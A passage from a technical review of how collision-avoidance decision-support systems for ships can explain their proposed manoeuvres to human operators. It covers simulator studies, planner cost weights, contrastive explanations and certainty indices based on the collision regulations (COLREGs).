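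The effect of extra reading time depends on when the operator starts reading. In the crossing encounter, each minute of delay before the starboard turn reduces the passing distance by about 0.07 nautical miles, or 140 metres. Spending an extra half-minute on the system's reasoning would take about 70 metres off a passing distance of 1.72 nautical miles, which is worthwhile. If the operator has only a minute to decide, the same half-minute takes up half the available time. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in extending their findings to time-critical uses.

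Operators often have the least time to read the system's reasoning in the traffic where it helps most. Where the sensors allow it, alerting operators earlier is better than hiding the analysis layer whenever time is short, because hiding it would remove it from some of the encounters where they most need it.

### Two studies in bridge simulators

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, tested a display that showed little more than a plan. Seven final-year deck-officer students, each with at least two years at sea, used a full bridge simulator with radar, electronic charts and a view of the water. The researchers told them they were in a remote operations centre, in charge of eight ships. When a ship needed help, a red flag appeared and the student went to that ship's bridge, with at least 60 seconds left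 before the ship had to manoeuvre.

The display showed a suggested route as a dotted red line on the chart. The students believed software had produced the routes, but an experienced navigator had drawn them in advance. The autopilot followed the route unless the student intervened. Each student completed eight scenarios based on real traffic around a ferry crossing in a Norwegian fjord. In four of them, the suggested route was deliberately poor but would not have caused a collision.

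Afterwards the students marked their opinions on scales that the researchers converted to percentages.

| Question | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system | 60% |
| Reliability | 61% |
| Trustworthiness | 58% |
| Comfort in relying on it for critical decisions | 44% |
| Ease of understanding how it reached its suggestions | 59% |
| Understanding of how it builds its picture of the traffic | 40% |
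| Importance of understanding its reasoning | 87% |

The averages mean little with only seven people, whose ratings of the same system's reliability ranged from 19 to 98 per cent. The interviews are more useful. The students said they could often work out the reason for a route from the traffic and the COLREGs, but five of them found this much harder when the system had considered more than one ship.

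In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and the suggested route passed astern of the first ship before turning to port to increase the distance from the second. Almost all the students thought the route turned to port and passed ahead of both. The dotted line showed where own ship would go, but the students also needed to know where the other two ships would be by the time it got there.

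The students mostly asked for things that the analysis layer and the third SAT level provide. All seven wanted a trial function that would run the situation forward and show how the manoeuvre would turn out. Four wanted to see which COLREGs rules the system had applied and why it assessed the manoeuvre as correct, and three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account. Two asked for several manoeuvres ranked by priority. All seven also thought the system should show how it built its picture of the traffic, which the input layer is meant to do.

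The study had no group with a more transparent display, so it cannot show that any of these additions would help. It also reports the students' opinions but not how often they followed the poor advice. Two of the students answered "no" when asked whether any suggestion had been misleading.

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) built layers from labels, diagrams and simulations, and tested them on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. They measured awareness with the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), in which researchers pause the simulation and ask participants what is happening.

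The participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 awareness, the projection of what will happen next, which is broadly consistent with the earlier students' requests. But the layers did not improve awareness equally at all three levels, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making.

The passivity is a concern because transparency is supposed to keep the operator involved. Operators may become passive because watching a projection of the ships passing safely gives them less reason to check the other vessel's heading or ask which rule applies. The study doesn't establish this, but it would be a mistake to choose a display only because navigators like it. A trial function that operators run themselves might keep them more active than a projection that is always on the screen, though this also needs testing.

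These results are less favourable than those from the 34 navigators, but the studies used different displays and tasks. One group interpreted information, while the other worked in a simulator. The benefit may shrink when people have to handle an encounter as it develops, but two studies are too few to say. Van de Merwe is also an author of both, so they are not fully independent.

### Evidence from outside shipping

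Little of the wider literature involves professionals. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened 1,575 papers and found 17 experimental studies that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Just over half were military, and none concerned ships. Eight used the SAT model. Twelve of the 17 used participants without professional expertise, mostly university students and local volunteers, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176.

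Of the nine studies that measured situation awareness, some found that transparency improved it and the rest found no effect. Only two studies found an increase in workload. In one of those, the increase came mainly from the "physical" part of the questionnaire, and the paper suggests that participants may have counted the extra reading as physical effort.

One study found that transparency improved awareness when measured with SAGAT, but not when participants rated their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that self-ratings may measure confidence instead. The ratings in the 2023 simulator study may have the same problem.

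The kind of task also mattered. In several studies where an agent proposed a plan, participants with more information made better decisions about whether to accept it. The benefits were less clear when people only monitored the automation. An operator of a collision-avoidance system does both, monitoring for hours and then judging a proposal within minutes, and the evidence that transparency helps is stronger for judging the proposal.

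Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency with licensed nuclear operators in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. They found benefits in two experiments where automation controlled individual components of the plant, but not in a third, where it carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' review, operators with these displays detected fewer deviations in the process and made fewer checks.

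A collision-avoidance system resembles the automation in the third experiment because it handles the whole task, from detection to manoeuvre. But that experiment changed both the kind of automation and where operators found the information. Overlays on the radar picture might avoid the problem if the separate displays caused it, but they may not help much if people find it harder to supervise automation that does a whole job.

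Meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of several experiments, have not settled whether transparency helps operators. Other researchers cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), along with earlier reviews, as evidence that people use transparent automation more accurately without taking longer or feeling a heavier workload. But Rajabiyazdi, at the University of Toronto, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

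These conclusions are compatible. Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice is only part of most tasks, so people may get better at it without a measurable gain in overall performance. Ten studies could also easily miss a modest benefit, especially one that appears only in some tasks. On ships, layers will probably help an operator judge a particular manoeuvre, but there is less reason to expect them to make the operator a better lookout.

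### What a still picture cannot test

A comprehension test cannot show whether a display would draw an operator's attention in time, because the navigator being tested is already looking at the traffic picture. On a real watch, the operator may be busy with another ship or may have stopped paying attention after an uneventful hour.

A still picture also rules out the bearing test, because it can't show whether the other vessel's bearing is changing. Viewers have to rely on the headings and labels that the system supplies, whereas a navigator on watch can also check the bearing. A still picture could therefore make transparency seem more valuable than it is. But it also leaves out some difficulties of a live display, where the track or a label may change each time the planner reruns.

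In a test like the 2024 experiment, navigators can also take longer to study the system's reasoning without another ship coming any closer. An operator at sea has to decide when to stop reading, and may stop too early or too late.

The choice of situations also limits the results. In the 70 situations that van de Merwe and colleagues prepared, own ship was never in conflict with more than one other ship, and there was no bad weather or technical failure. This made the situations easier to control, but the results mainly concern how well navigators understand a system that is working properly. Noticing that the system has gone wrong is a different skill, because an operator could understand why it is turning to 030 degrees and still not notice that the fishing boat has no green circle.

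Simulators deal with some of these problems. In Madsen and colleagues' 2023 study, the ships moved, the students had little time and half the advice was poor. But a red flag announced every scenario, and the students knew each one called for a decision. A better test would put operators in charge of several ships for full watches and have the system misread an encounter only occasionally.

Such a test would be slow. If a watch contained ten encounters and the system misread one in 200, the researchers would see about one error in every 20 watches, and they would need many errors to compare two displays. They could plant errors more often, but the participants would then learn to expect them and check the screen more carefully than an operator who has seen the system work correctly for months.

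## Showing alternative manoeuvres and the reasons for choosing between them

The overlays tested so far show the manoeuvre the system chose and omit the ones it rejected. An operator who doubts the turn to 030 degrees can see which vessels the software detected and which rule it applied, but not whether slowing down would also have worked or why the planner ranked it lower. The planner already has this information because it scores every option before choosing one.

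### How a planner generates and scores manoeuvres

Jose and colleagues use a planner that works by simulation-based model predictive control. It simulates every candidate manoeuvre, carries out only the first five seconds of the one with the lowest total cost, then plans again with fresh data.

Suppose the planner tried course changes in steps of 15 degrees, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard, and combined each with full speed, half speed and a stop. It would have 39 candidates. For each one, the simulation includes own ship's return to the planned route, and the planner adds up seven costs:

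- the risk of collision with other vessels
- any breach of the COLREGs
- a transition cost, which also relates to the COLREGs
- departure from the autopilot's planned speed
- departure from its planned course
- change from the previous speed
- change from the previous course

At 12 knots, own ship covers about 31 metres in each five-second step. In the 16 minutes between the starboard turn and the closest point, the planner would run nearly 200 times.

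A single candidate cannot express a plan with more than one stage, such as passing astern of one ship and then turning to port to avoid another. The planner can still produce such a track by changing its choice as the encounter develops. But Jose and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation of any one choice covers only the immediate step.

The four manoeuvres in the crossing encounter show how the sum works. The scoring rules below are invented and much simpler than a real planner's:

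- **Collision risk:** 50 points for each nautical mile by which the CPA falls short of 2.0.
- **COLREGs:** 40 points if own ship fails to keep clear or passes ahead of the other vessel.
- **Departure from the plan:** 6 points per knot and 0.5 points per degree.
- **Change from the previous command:** 1 point per knot and 0.1 points per degree.

The transition cost is zero throughout.

| Invented cost | Holds course and speed | Turns 30° to starboard | Slows to 6 knots | Turns 30° to port |
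|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 89.5 | 14 | 0 | 34.5 |
| COLREGs | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Departure from planned speed | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Departure from planned course | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Change from previous speed | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Change from previous course | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **129.5** | **32** | **42** | **92.5** |

The starboard turn comes out ten points ahead only because the planner penalises lost speed so heavily. If the designer had set the penalty for leaving the planned speed at 4 points per knot instead of 6, slowing down would have received 30 penalty points and the planner would have proposed it in the same traffic. A proposal therefore depends partly on the encounter and partly on weights that somebody set long before.

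### What the operator can do with the options

A display can present the planner's results in several forms. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance*, sort these forms by what they let the operator do. The operator can switch to manual control with any of them.

| The system shows | The operator can also |
|---|---|
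| One safe manoeuvre | Accept it |
| The best manoeuvre by some measure | Accept it or change the measure |
| Several safe manoeuvres | Pick one |
| A continuous range of safe manoeuvres | Choose any manoeuvre in the range |
| All the dangerous manoeuvres | Choose any other manoeuvre, or check one of their own |

They argue for showing more than one manoeuvre because an operator who rejects a single proposal has to analyse the encounter again, find another manoeuvre and judge from experience whether it is safe. In the crossing encounter, the operator would have to do this within the same 21 minutes as everything else.

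### Porathe's coloured tracks

Porathe sketches a display for a crossing much like the example, with a ship approaching from starboard. A solid green line shows the system's choice, a starboard turn that takes own ship behind the other vessel. A certainty index of "98" appears beside the line and could be a probability or just a score. Dashed green lines show other manoeuvres that comply with the COLREGs, and yellow and red lines show manoeuvres that do not. The operator can override the system by clicking on a different line.

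In the crossing encounter, the line along 030 degrees would be solid green and the line for slowing down would be dashed green. The port turn and the present course would be yellow or red. Porathe does not explain the difference between yellow and red. Yellow would make sense for a manoeuvre that breaks a rule but keeps a reasonable distance, like the port turn at 1.31 miles, and red for one that leads to a near miss.

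Slowing down is hard to show in this way. Own ship would continue north, so the line for slowing down would lie on top of the line for doing nothing, even though own ship would pass 2.06 miles from the other vessel if it slowed down and 0.21 miles if it did nothing. Jose and colleagues' interface avoids the problem by drawing each track as a row of dots spaced in proportion to speed.

The colours also depend on the system's classification of the encounter. If the software has misclassified the crossing as a head-on meeting, it will still colour the starboard turn green and the port turn yellow or red, and the operator would see several options that were all judged against the wrong rule.

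### A map of safe and dangerous manoeuvres

Huang and colleagues' own display is a graph with change of heading on the horizontal axis and change of speed on the vertical axis, so every point is a manoeuvre. A red region contains the manoeuvres that lead to a collision, the blank area contains the safe ones, and an asterisk marks the system's suggestion. The operator can choose any blank point instead, but choosing a red one sets off an alarm.

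The software finds the red region with a velocity obstacle method, which looks for changes of course and speed that would bring own ship within a set distance of the other vessel at any future moment. Huang, Chen and van Gelder (2019) developed the version behind this display, in *Generalized velocity obstacle algorithm for preventing ship collisions at sea*, to avoid some common simplifications, such as assuming that other ships never change velocity.

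The set distance, which was 0.2 nautical miles in the 2020 simulations, strongly affects which courses the map shows as safe. At that distance, using the constant-velocity formulas from earlier, the red band for the crossing encounter at 12 knots would run from almost straight ahead to about 8 degrees to port. Own ship's present course has a CPA of 0.21 miles, so it would lie just outside the band, and the map would show a pass of about 390 metres as safe. At 0.5 miles, the band would run from 14 degrees to port to 6 degrees to starboard, with the present course well inside it. A single hard edge hides how close a manoeuvre comes to the limit. Contour lines for different passing distances would show this better.

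The map also ignores the COLREGs. In a simulated encounter where own ship had to give way, the automatic mode suggested a turn to port. Huang and colleagues deliberately leave the operator to judge compliance while the computer handles the geometry. They argue that the regulations do not list every permissible action and that navigators interpret them differently.

That is a weak argument for a supervised ship, because the system carries out its suggestion unless the operator intervenes. If nobody intervened, the give-way vessel would turn to port. Huang and colleagues accept that a designer could add a rule against port turns in simple encounters like this one. Such a rule would be sensible, and the operator could then focus on harder cases.

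The map usefully shows the effect of waiting. The blank area shrinks as the ships approach, and once it is gone, the system can no longer find a manoeuvre by which own ship alone can avoid the collision. Huang and colleagues suggest that operators could postpone action until that point, but this would be hard to reconcile with the duty to act in ample time, so the shrinking area is more useful as a reason to act early.

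They tested the design only in computer simulations, so they did not show that an operator can read the map quickly or connect a point on a graph with a ship on radar.

### Wärtsilä's suggestions in a bridge simulator

Navigators have tried a simpler form of this idea in Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a decision-support system from the marine technology company Wärtsilä. It shows one main suggestion, a change of course or speed, with alternatives on separate tiles beside it. A "play ahead" function runs a chosen manoeuvre forward on the screen, assuming other ships keep their course and speed.

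Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, tested it with 19 Swedish navigators in a simulator at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) covers the same experiment but concentrates on the interviews. Seven of the participants were final-year students, and the rest included ship's officers, pilots and teachers. Fifteen of the 19 already had a positive view of decision support.

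Participants took part three at a time, each steering a ship in the same traffic, sometimes with AIM and sometimes without. Before each scenario they wrote down their plans, which the researchers compared with AIM's opening suggestions.

| AIM's suggestion | Plans that matched it |
|---|---|
| Main suggestion | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| First alternative | 17 of 55 (30.9%) |
| Second alternative | 5 of 43 (11.6%) |

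Only 17 of the 40 cases in the first figure were close matches. In the other 23, the navigator planned the same type of manoeuvre but later, and therefore with a larger change of course or speed. Weber and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of whether participants could already see AIM's suggestions when they wrote their plans. Seeing the suggestions would have raised the agreement.

AIM may also have changed what some navigators did. In 11 of 29 cases, the navigator departed from the original plan and did what AIM had suggested. But other ships were moving unpredictably at the same time, so some of these navigators might have changed their plans anyway.

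The timing of a suggestion depends on the operator's settings. In the experiment, AIM looked for ships that would pass within 0.5 nautical miles in the next 24 minutes. A longer warning time produces an earlier suggestion with a smaller turn, which can conflict with the COLREGs' requirement that an alteration be large enough to notice. In the crossing encounter, an immediate 6-degree turn to starboard by own ship would satisfy the 0.5-mile setting, but the other vessel could easily overlook it.

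#### A suggestion without a reason

A suggestion can be defensible and still puzzle a navigator. In one scenario, a ship called Alpha was overtaking Charlie while meeting Bravo head-on at a distance of 12 miles. AIM advised Alpha to turn to port, although the head-on rule prescribes a turn to starboard, and advised Bravo to turn to starboard. If both ships had followed this advice, they could have created a new crossing encounter.

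Weber and colleagues see a case for the port turn because there was land to starboard, Bravo was still far away, and turning to port would keep Alpha clear of Charlie. But only one participant had considered the manoeuvre. AIM did not give these reasons, so a navigator could not tell whether the software had taken the land and the distance to Bravo into account or had left Bravo out of its calculation.

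Participants complained that AIM was a "black box" and wanted to know how and why it made its suggestions. Aylward and colleagues found that when an early suggestion disagreed with a navigator's own plan, the navigator tended to dismiss the system, sometimes as dangerous. Navigators who agreed with it at first were more tolerant of later disagreements. Both reactions had little to do with the quality of the suggestions, and if AIM had explained its suggestions, navigators could at least have judged its reasons.

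One alternative AIM showed was a full 360-degree turn intended for emergencies. AIM did not label it as such, and some participants took it for an equally valid choice. Others had the same difficulty when their ship was the stand-on vessel. AIM still showed them a manoeuvre at least 15 minutes ahead, but they were meant to use it only if the other ships failed to keep clear.

#### Playing the manoeuvre ahead

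The participants particularly valued "play ahead", which showed them how a manoeuvre might turn out and when they could return to their route. They found this difficult to judge from radar. The students in Madsen and colleagues' simulator study asked for much the same thing.

The weakness of "play ahead" is that it assumes no other ship will manoeuvre, so it cannot help navigators predict what other ships will do. They could use that help, since they predicted correctly or almost correctly in only 67 of 109 cases. Some participants suggested that ships should exchange their planned routes, which would replace the assumption with better information whenever the ships kept to those routes.

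### Contrastive explanations

Jose and colleagues try to supply the reason that AIM's users found missing. They draw on social science research, which found that people asking for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind. A navigator is more likely to ask why the system turned to starboard instead of slowing down than to want every cause of the turn. An explanation that answers such a question is called *contrastive*.

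#### The definition

Let τ* be the manoeuvre that the system proposes and τ′ the one that the operator wants to compare it with. Each cost f in the planner's sum gives one value for τ* and another for τ′ in the same situation S. The possible reasons for choosing τ* are the costs on which it does better:

F_exp = { f : f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′) }

To avoid overloading the operator, the display reports only one of them, the cost with the largest difference f(S, τ′) − f(S, τ*).

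This method will almost always find a reason. The total for τ* cannot exceed the total for τ′, or the planner would have chosen τ′. So τ* must do better on at least one cost, unless the two manoeuvres score the same on all of them.

The raw scores would mean little to a navigator, so the software expresses collision risk as a CPA distance, a breach of the COLREGs as a rule number, and the speed and course scores as changes in knots or degrees. It then inserts these values into a prepared sentence.

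#### The choice of comparison

The interface always compares the proposed manoeuvre with the planned route, to show why the ship should act at all. At the same time, it compares the manoeuvre with an alternative of a particular kind: a slower speed, a port turn, a starboard turn, or a course closer to the original route or farther from it. The software picks the alternative of that kind with the lowest total cost. The researchers chose the kind for each encounter in their study, but a finished system could let the operator choose.

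With the invented costs above, the proposed starboard turn would produce these explanations:

| Compared with | Costs on which the starboard turn does better | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Holding course and speed | Collision risk (by 75.5), COLREGs (40) | Passes at 1.72 nautical miles instead of 0.21 |
| Turning 30° to port | COLREGs (40), collision risk (20.5) | Complies with Rule 15 |
| Slowing to 6 knots | Departure from planned speed (36), change of speed (6) | Keeps 12 knots instead of slowing to 6 |

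Some comparisons expose a mistake better than others. If the software had misclassified the encounter as head-on, it would cite Rule 14 instead of Rule 15 in the comparison with the port turn, and an attentive operator could object. The comparison with slowing down would probably look the same. None of the three would reveal a fishing boat that the software had missed, because the boat would not contribute to any of the costs.

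A more general weakness is that the method reports only points in the proposal's favour. If own ship slowed down instead of turning to starboard, it would pass 0.34 miles farther from the other vessel and stay on its planned course. The explanation omits both advantages, so it is accurate but one-sided. The software could easily add the alternative's largest advantage, for example "keeps 12 knots, but passes 0.34 miles closer". The operator could then decide whether maintaining speed was worth passing closer.

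#### When the explanation appears

If the operator sees an explanation only when the ship starts to turn, it is too late to influence the decision. Jose and colleagues' software therefore simulates future traffic in five-second steps, running the planner at each step until the planner first departs from the planned course or speed. It then shows the explanation for that future moment while the ship is still on its original course. Predictions become less reliable further ahead, so the software limits how far into the future it searches.

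### The study with four officers

Four experienced officers, who all held or had held management-level certificates, tried the interface. Each watched videos of four encounters and decided whether to accept or decline the proposed manoeuvre. They could pause and rewind, although the researchers reminded them that time was short.

| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Two encounters with a single vessel | All four, both times | None |
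| Two vessels head-on | One | Three |
| Two crossing vessels, one of which had to give way to own ship | Three | One |

The three officers who declined the proposal in the head-on encounter wanted to contact the other vessels and choose an alternative that broke one of the COLREGs. A better-worded explanation could not have satisfied them, because the planner has no cost for an agreement reached by radio, and its explanations can cover only the considerations that its designers included in the cost calculation.

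But the officers' preference for talking by radio is not obviously right. Weber and colleagues note that maritime guidance warns against using radio to settle who will keep clear, and that investigators still find such calls before collisions. The navigators in the Chalmers simulator could radio real people on the other bridges, but hardly did. The officers may have wanted to talk because they were facing two ships at once, or because they were watching a video and had no other way to find out what those ships intended.

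The one officer who accepted the proposal said that the comparison had helped in deciding to do so. This is also weak evidence, because all four officers saw the explanations in every encounter and the study cannot show what they would have decided without them.

The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for supervision and for understanding the system's reasoning. They were less sure that the information was enough to decide whether to accept a manoeuvre, perhaps because the interface lacked the usual radar tools and a camera view. Jose and colleagues warn that new tools often get favourable ratings that fade as the novelty wears off.

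The simulated vessel was also an agile eight-metre boat. One participant thought comparisons would be more useful on a large ship, which responds slowly and makes a poor choice harder to reverse. That is plausible, but the four encounters did not test it.

### Importance scores

A system can also explain a decision by scoring how much each factor influenced it. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) used this approach in an online survey of seafarers and nautical students in Antwerp. Respondents first judged close encounters from still images of the chart and traffic display. They then saw the images again with an assistant's decision and importance scores for speed and rudder.

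Of 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents generally found the assistant's output easy to understand, but they rarely changed their decision after seeing it. They trusted the assistant about as much in a crowded encounter as in a simple one.

This does not show that the explanations failed, because the assistant was always right and most respondents had already judged the encounters correctly, so they had little reason to change their minds. Nobody saw the assistant's decision without the scores, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. A statistical analysis also found that the questions about explanations measured three different things, so an average "explanation score" would be hard to interpret.

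The larger problem is that importance scores themselves can leave out the reason for a manoeuvre. In the crossing encounter, a display might rate rudder as highly important and speed as unimportant. The operator would learn that the system had decided mainly to steer, which the planned track already shows, but not why it chose starboard over port. The scores might also be the same if the software had misread the encounter. A contrastive explanation can at least give a distance or a rule that the operator can check against the radar picture.

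### One option or several

None of these studies compared showing one option with showing several. The Chalmers results suggest that a single suggestion would often be enough, because it broadly matched most of the navigators' plans. A second still seems worth showing, because some navigators found their own plan among the alternatives.

Several options take longer to read than one, and they can mislead if the display does not rank them or mark which are for emergencies. Three of the four officers in Jose and colleagues' study preferred to choose the comparison themselves. One suggested that the system offer a first alternative and let the supervisor replace it, which seems a good compromise. The display would then show the proposal, the present course and one alternative, and the supervisor could open the others with a click.

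One officer considered speed reductions unnecessary because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. Huang and colleagues' system similarly penalises changes of speed much more heavily than changes of heading. But if the undetected fishing boat lies on a bearing of 030 degrees, the first alternative, slowing down, is the better manoeuvre in the crossing encounter. Own ship would pass a mile from the boat and just over two miles from the other vessel. An operator who had spotted the boat on radar would want that option on the screen.

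### Explanations on demand or all the time

The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear. One paid little attention to them in the first encounter because the track was clear enough without them. Another thought they would be useful with several ships and could shorten reaction times. Overall, the ratings suggested that explanations added to the workload, and Jose and colleagues propose showing them on request or only in some encounters. Respondents to the Antwerp survey similarly worried about distraction and additional alarms on the bridge.

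Operators will request an explanation only when something seems wrong, and they will have no reason to request one when the system misreads a crossing encounter as head-on. This is another reason to always show the type of encounter and the rule applied on the screen.

In simple traffic, the system can show the comparison of costs only when the operator asks for it. With several ships, the operator may be too busy to ask, so the system could open it automatically. It could also do so when the two best candidates have nearly equal total costs, because a slightly different set of weights would then have produced a different manoeuvre, and the operator's judgement may be as good as the designer's.

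## What a certainty index measures and how it is computed

A certainty index beside the plan could show the operator how doubtful the system's choice is. Porathe calls the "98" in the sketch of coloured tracks "some kind of certainty index" but does not define it. A designer could use at least four quantities for this number, and their values can differ widely for the same manoeuvre.

### Four things "98" could mean

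| Quantity | Meaning of "98" beside the turn to 030 degrees |
|---|---|
| Classification | There is a 98 per cent chance that this is a crossing in which own ship gives way |
| Safety | There is a 98 per cent chance that the turn keeps own ship a safe distance from the other vessel |
| Preference | The turn scored much better than the other candidates |
| Track record | Out of every 100 similar proposals, 98 turned out well |

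If own ship has no good options left, the best candidate manoeuvre may be much better than the rest and still have only a 60 per cent chance of passing safely. If the software has mistaken a crossing for a head-on encounter, the turn may be safe even though the classification is wrong. A newly installed system has no track record, even if its other figures are high.

Robotics researchers divide a machine's self-confidence in a similar way. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) describes a framework with separate scores for, among other things, whether the planning software's approximations suit the task, what outcomes to expect and how the system did on earlier problems. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) also includes a score for whether the machine's model of the task is good enough. The framework can merge the scores into one figure, but the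 separate scores would be more useful to an operator because each calls for a different check. An operator has reason to check the other vessel's heading when the classification is in doubt and to compare another manoeuvre when the safety figure is low.

### Where the doubt comes from

Measurement errors matter most when two vessels will pass close to each other. If own ship holds its course in the crossing encounter, it will pass 0.21 nautical miles astern of the other vessel. But if the other vessel is really making 11 knots instead of 12, own ship will pass just ahead of it, at 0.04 miles or about 80 metres. At 13 knots the distance is 0.45 miles. The turn to 030 degrees is much less sensitive to such errors, as one knot either way changes its CPA from 1.72 miles to 1.58 or 1.85. There can therefore be little doubt that the turn removes the danger even when sensor errors make it very uncertain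 how serious the danger is.

The planner also simulates own ship, and a loaded ship may turn or slow down less quickly than the simulation predicts. If own ship completed its turn three minutes late, its passing distance would shrink by about 0.2 miles.

The other vessel's intentions have to be inferred, because no sensor measures them. *Intention modeling and inference for autonomous collision avoidance at sea* does this with a Bayesian network, a model that starts with a probability for each intention and revises it as the other ship's behavior is observed. The starting probabilities depend on the location and the relative size of the ships. The network allows for ships that interpret the COLREGs differently, so it can also identify encounters prone to misunderstanding. *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024)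 proposes a planner that chooses own ship's movements partly to find out how the other vessel intends to pass.

The rules add doubt that better sensors cannot remove. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) points out that they were written in the 1970s for human seafarers. Software needs exact limits, and designers choose different ones. *Stochastic COLREGs Evaluation for Safe Navigation under Uncertainty* (Hansen, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) uses a head-on sector that extends 5 degrees either side of the bow, while *Staying on Spec* (2026) uses 10 degrees. If another vessel is 5.5 degrees off the port bow, software using the first limit can therefore treat it as crossing and hold course, while software using the second can treat it as head-on and turn.

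### The probability that a rule applies

Hansen and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, calculate how measurement error affects the classification. Tracking software estimates each vessel's position, course and speed, and also how large the errors in those estimates are likely to be. The method uses both:

1. Draw one possible position, course and speed for each vessel from the range of likely errors.
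2. Calculate the CPA, the TCPA and the bearing of each vessel as seen from the other.
3. Sort each bearing into one of four sectors (ahead, starboard, astern or port), and look up which rule the pair of sectors implies and whether own ship must give way.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times and count how often each answer comes up.

Both bearings are needed because own ship could be either meeting or overtaking a vessel dead ahead. Own ship lies ahead of that vessel when the two are meeting, and astern of it when overtaking.

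The probability that own ship has to give way is then:

P(give way) = P(CPA ≤ d) × P(a give-way rule applies, given CPA ≤ d)

Here d is the radius of the comfort zone, the distance the navigator wants to keep clear. Hansen and colleagues set it at 150 metres, five times the length of their 30-metre ship.

A plus-or-minus figure for the CPA would not serve the same purpose, because CPA can't be less than zero and the shape of its error distribution changes with the bearing of the other vessel. Hansen and colleagues therefore work from the samples. They compare two ways of turning samples into probabilities. One fits a smooth curve to the samples, and the other runs each sample through rule-classifying software and counts the results. The two agree closely, but the curve depends on how much smoothing the designer applies. For one set of data, three standard methods of choosing the smoothing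 width gave widths of 1.2, 4.5 and 12.8.

They simulated three encounters at six levels of tracking error. The table gives the results of the counting method.

| Relative tracking error | Crossing: chance of passing within 150 m | Crossing: chance that Rule 15 applies | Almost head-on: chance that own ship gives way | Almost overtaking: chance that own ship gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
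| 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 5.0 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The simulated crossing is much like the crossing encounter, but on a smaller scale. The other vessel approaches from starboard, heads west at own ship's speed and will pass 177 metres away. A single index could not express both certainty about the rule and the chance of passing too close, because the software identifies the rule with certainty at every level of error, while the chance of passing too close ranges from 5 to 39 per cent.

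That chance also falls again when the tracking gets much worse. With accurate tracking, nearly all the samples lie close to the true distance of 177 metres, just outside the comfort zone. As the error grows, more of them fall inside the zone. With a very large error, they scatter so widely that most fall outside it. The arithmetic is correct, but an operator who saw only this figure would see the risk drop from 39 to 13 per cent because the radar had got worse. The display should therefore also show the quality of the tracking.

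The paper also defines the probability of standing on as one minus the probability of giving way, which could mislead in the same way. In the crossing with the worst tracking, this probability would be 87 per cent, although own ship is certainly not the stand-on vessel. The 87 per cent is the chance that the vessels will pass far enough apart for neither to have a duty to give way or stand on.

The method is most useful near the border between two rules. In the almost head-on encounter, the other vessel is 5.5 degrees off the port bow, half a degree outside the head-on sector. Software that ignored measurement error would have own ship hold its course. With moderate measurement error, there is about an even chance that own ship has to give way. Rules 13 and 14 require a navigator who is in doubt to assume the overtaking or head-on case, and own ship has to act in both.

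Hansen and colleagues ask how large the probability must be before it counts as "doubt". They discuss a limit of 5 per cent, borrowed from statistical testing, and argue that the limit should be below 25 per cent. In their results, own ship would give way in 17 of the 18 cases with a 5 per cent limit and in 14 with a 25 per cent limit. They leave the choice to the designer. A lower limit isn't always more cautious, because a stand-on vessel that turns unexpectedly can upset a manoeuvre the give-way vessel has already begun.

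These were simulations with one other vessel at a time. They also assumed that the software identifies the type of vessel correctly and that its errors follow a bell curve once a filter has removed the effect of waves. If the tracking software underestimates its errors, every probability in the table changes.

### The probability that a plan is safe

The idea of calculating a probability of conflict is older in aviation. According to *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2023), in 1997 Paielli and Erzberger proposed a method for aircraft that compares predicted paths and assumes that errors follow a bell curve. *Risk-based Traffic Rules Compliant Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships*, a doctoral thesis, develops two estimators for ships that sample the other vessel's possible positions and velocities.

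Errors in position and speed are only part of the problem, because the other vessel may also change course. The planner can allow for this by listing what the other vessel might do and taking a weighted average:

P(safe | plan) = Σ P(h) × P(safe | plan, h)

Each h is one possible behaviour of the other vessel, P(h) is its probability, and P(safe | plan, h) is the chance that the plan works if the other vessel behaves that way. The sum runs over all the behaviours on the list, and their probabilities must add up to one.

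For the crossing encounter, "safe" means a distance of at least 0.5 nautical miles. The other vessel should hold its course and speed, but it might slow to 6 knots or turn 30 degrees to port. The distances and times below come from the constant-velocity formulas, on the assumption that both ships act at once.

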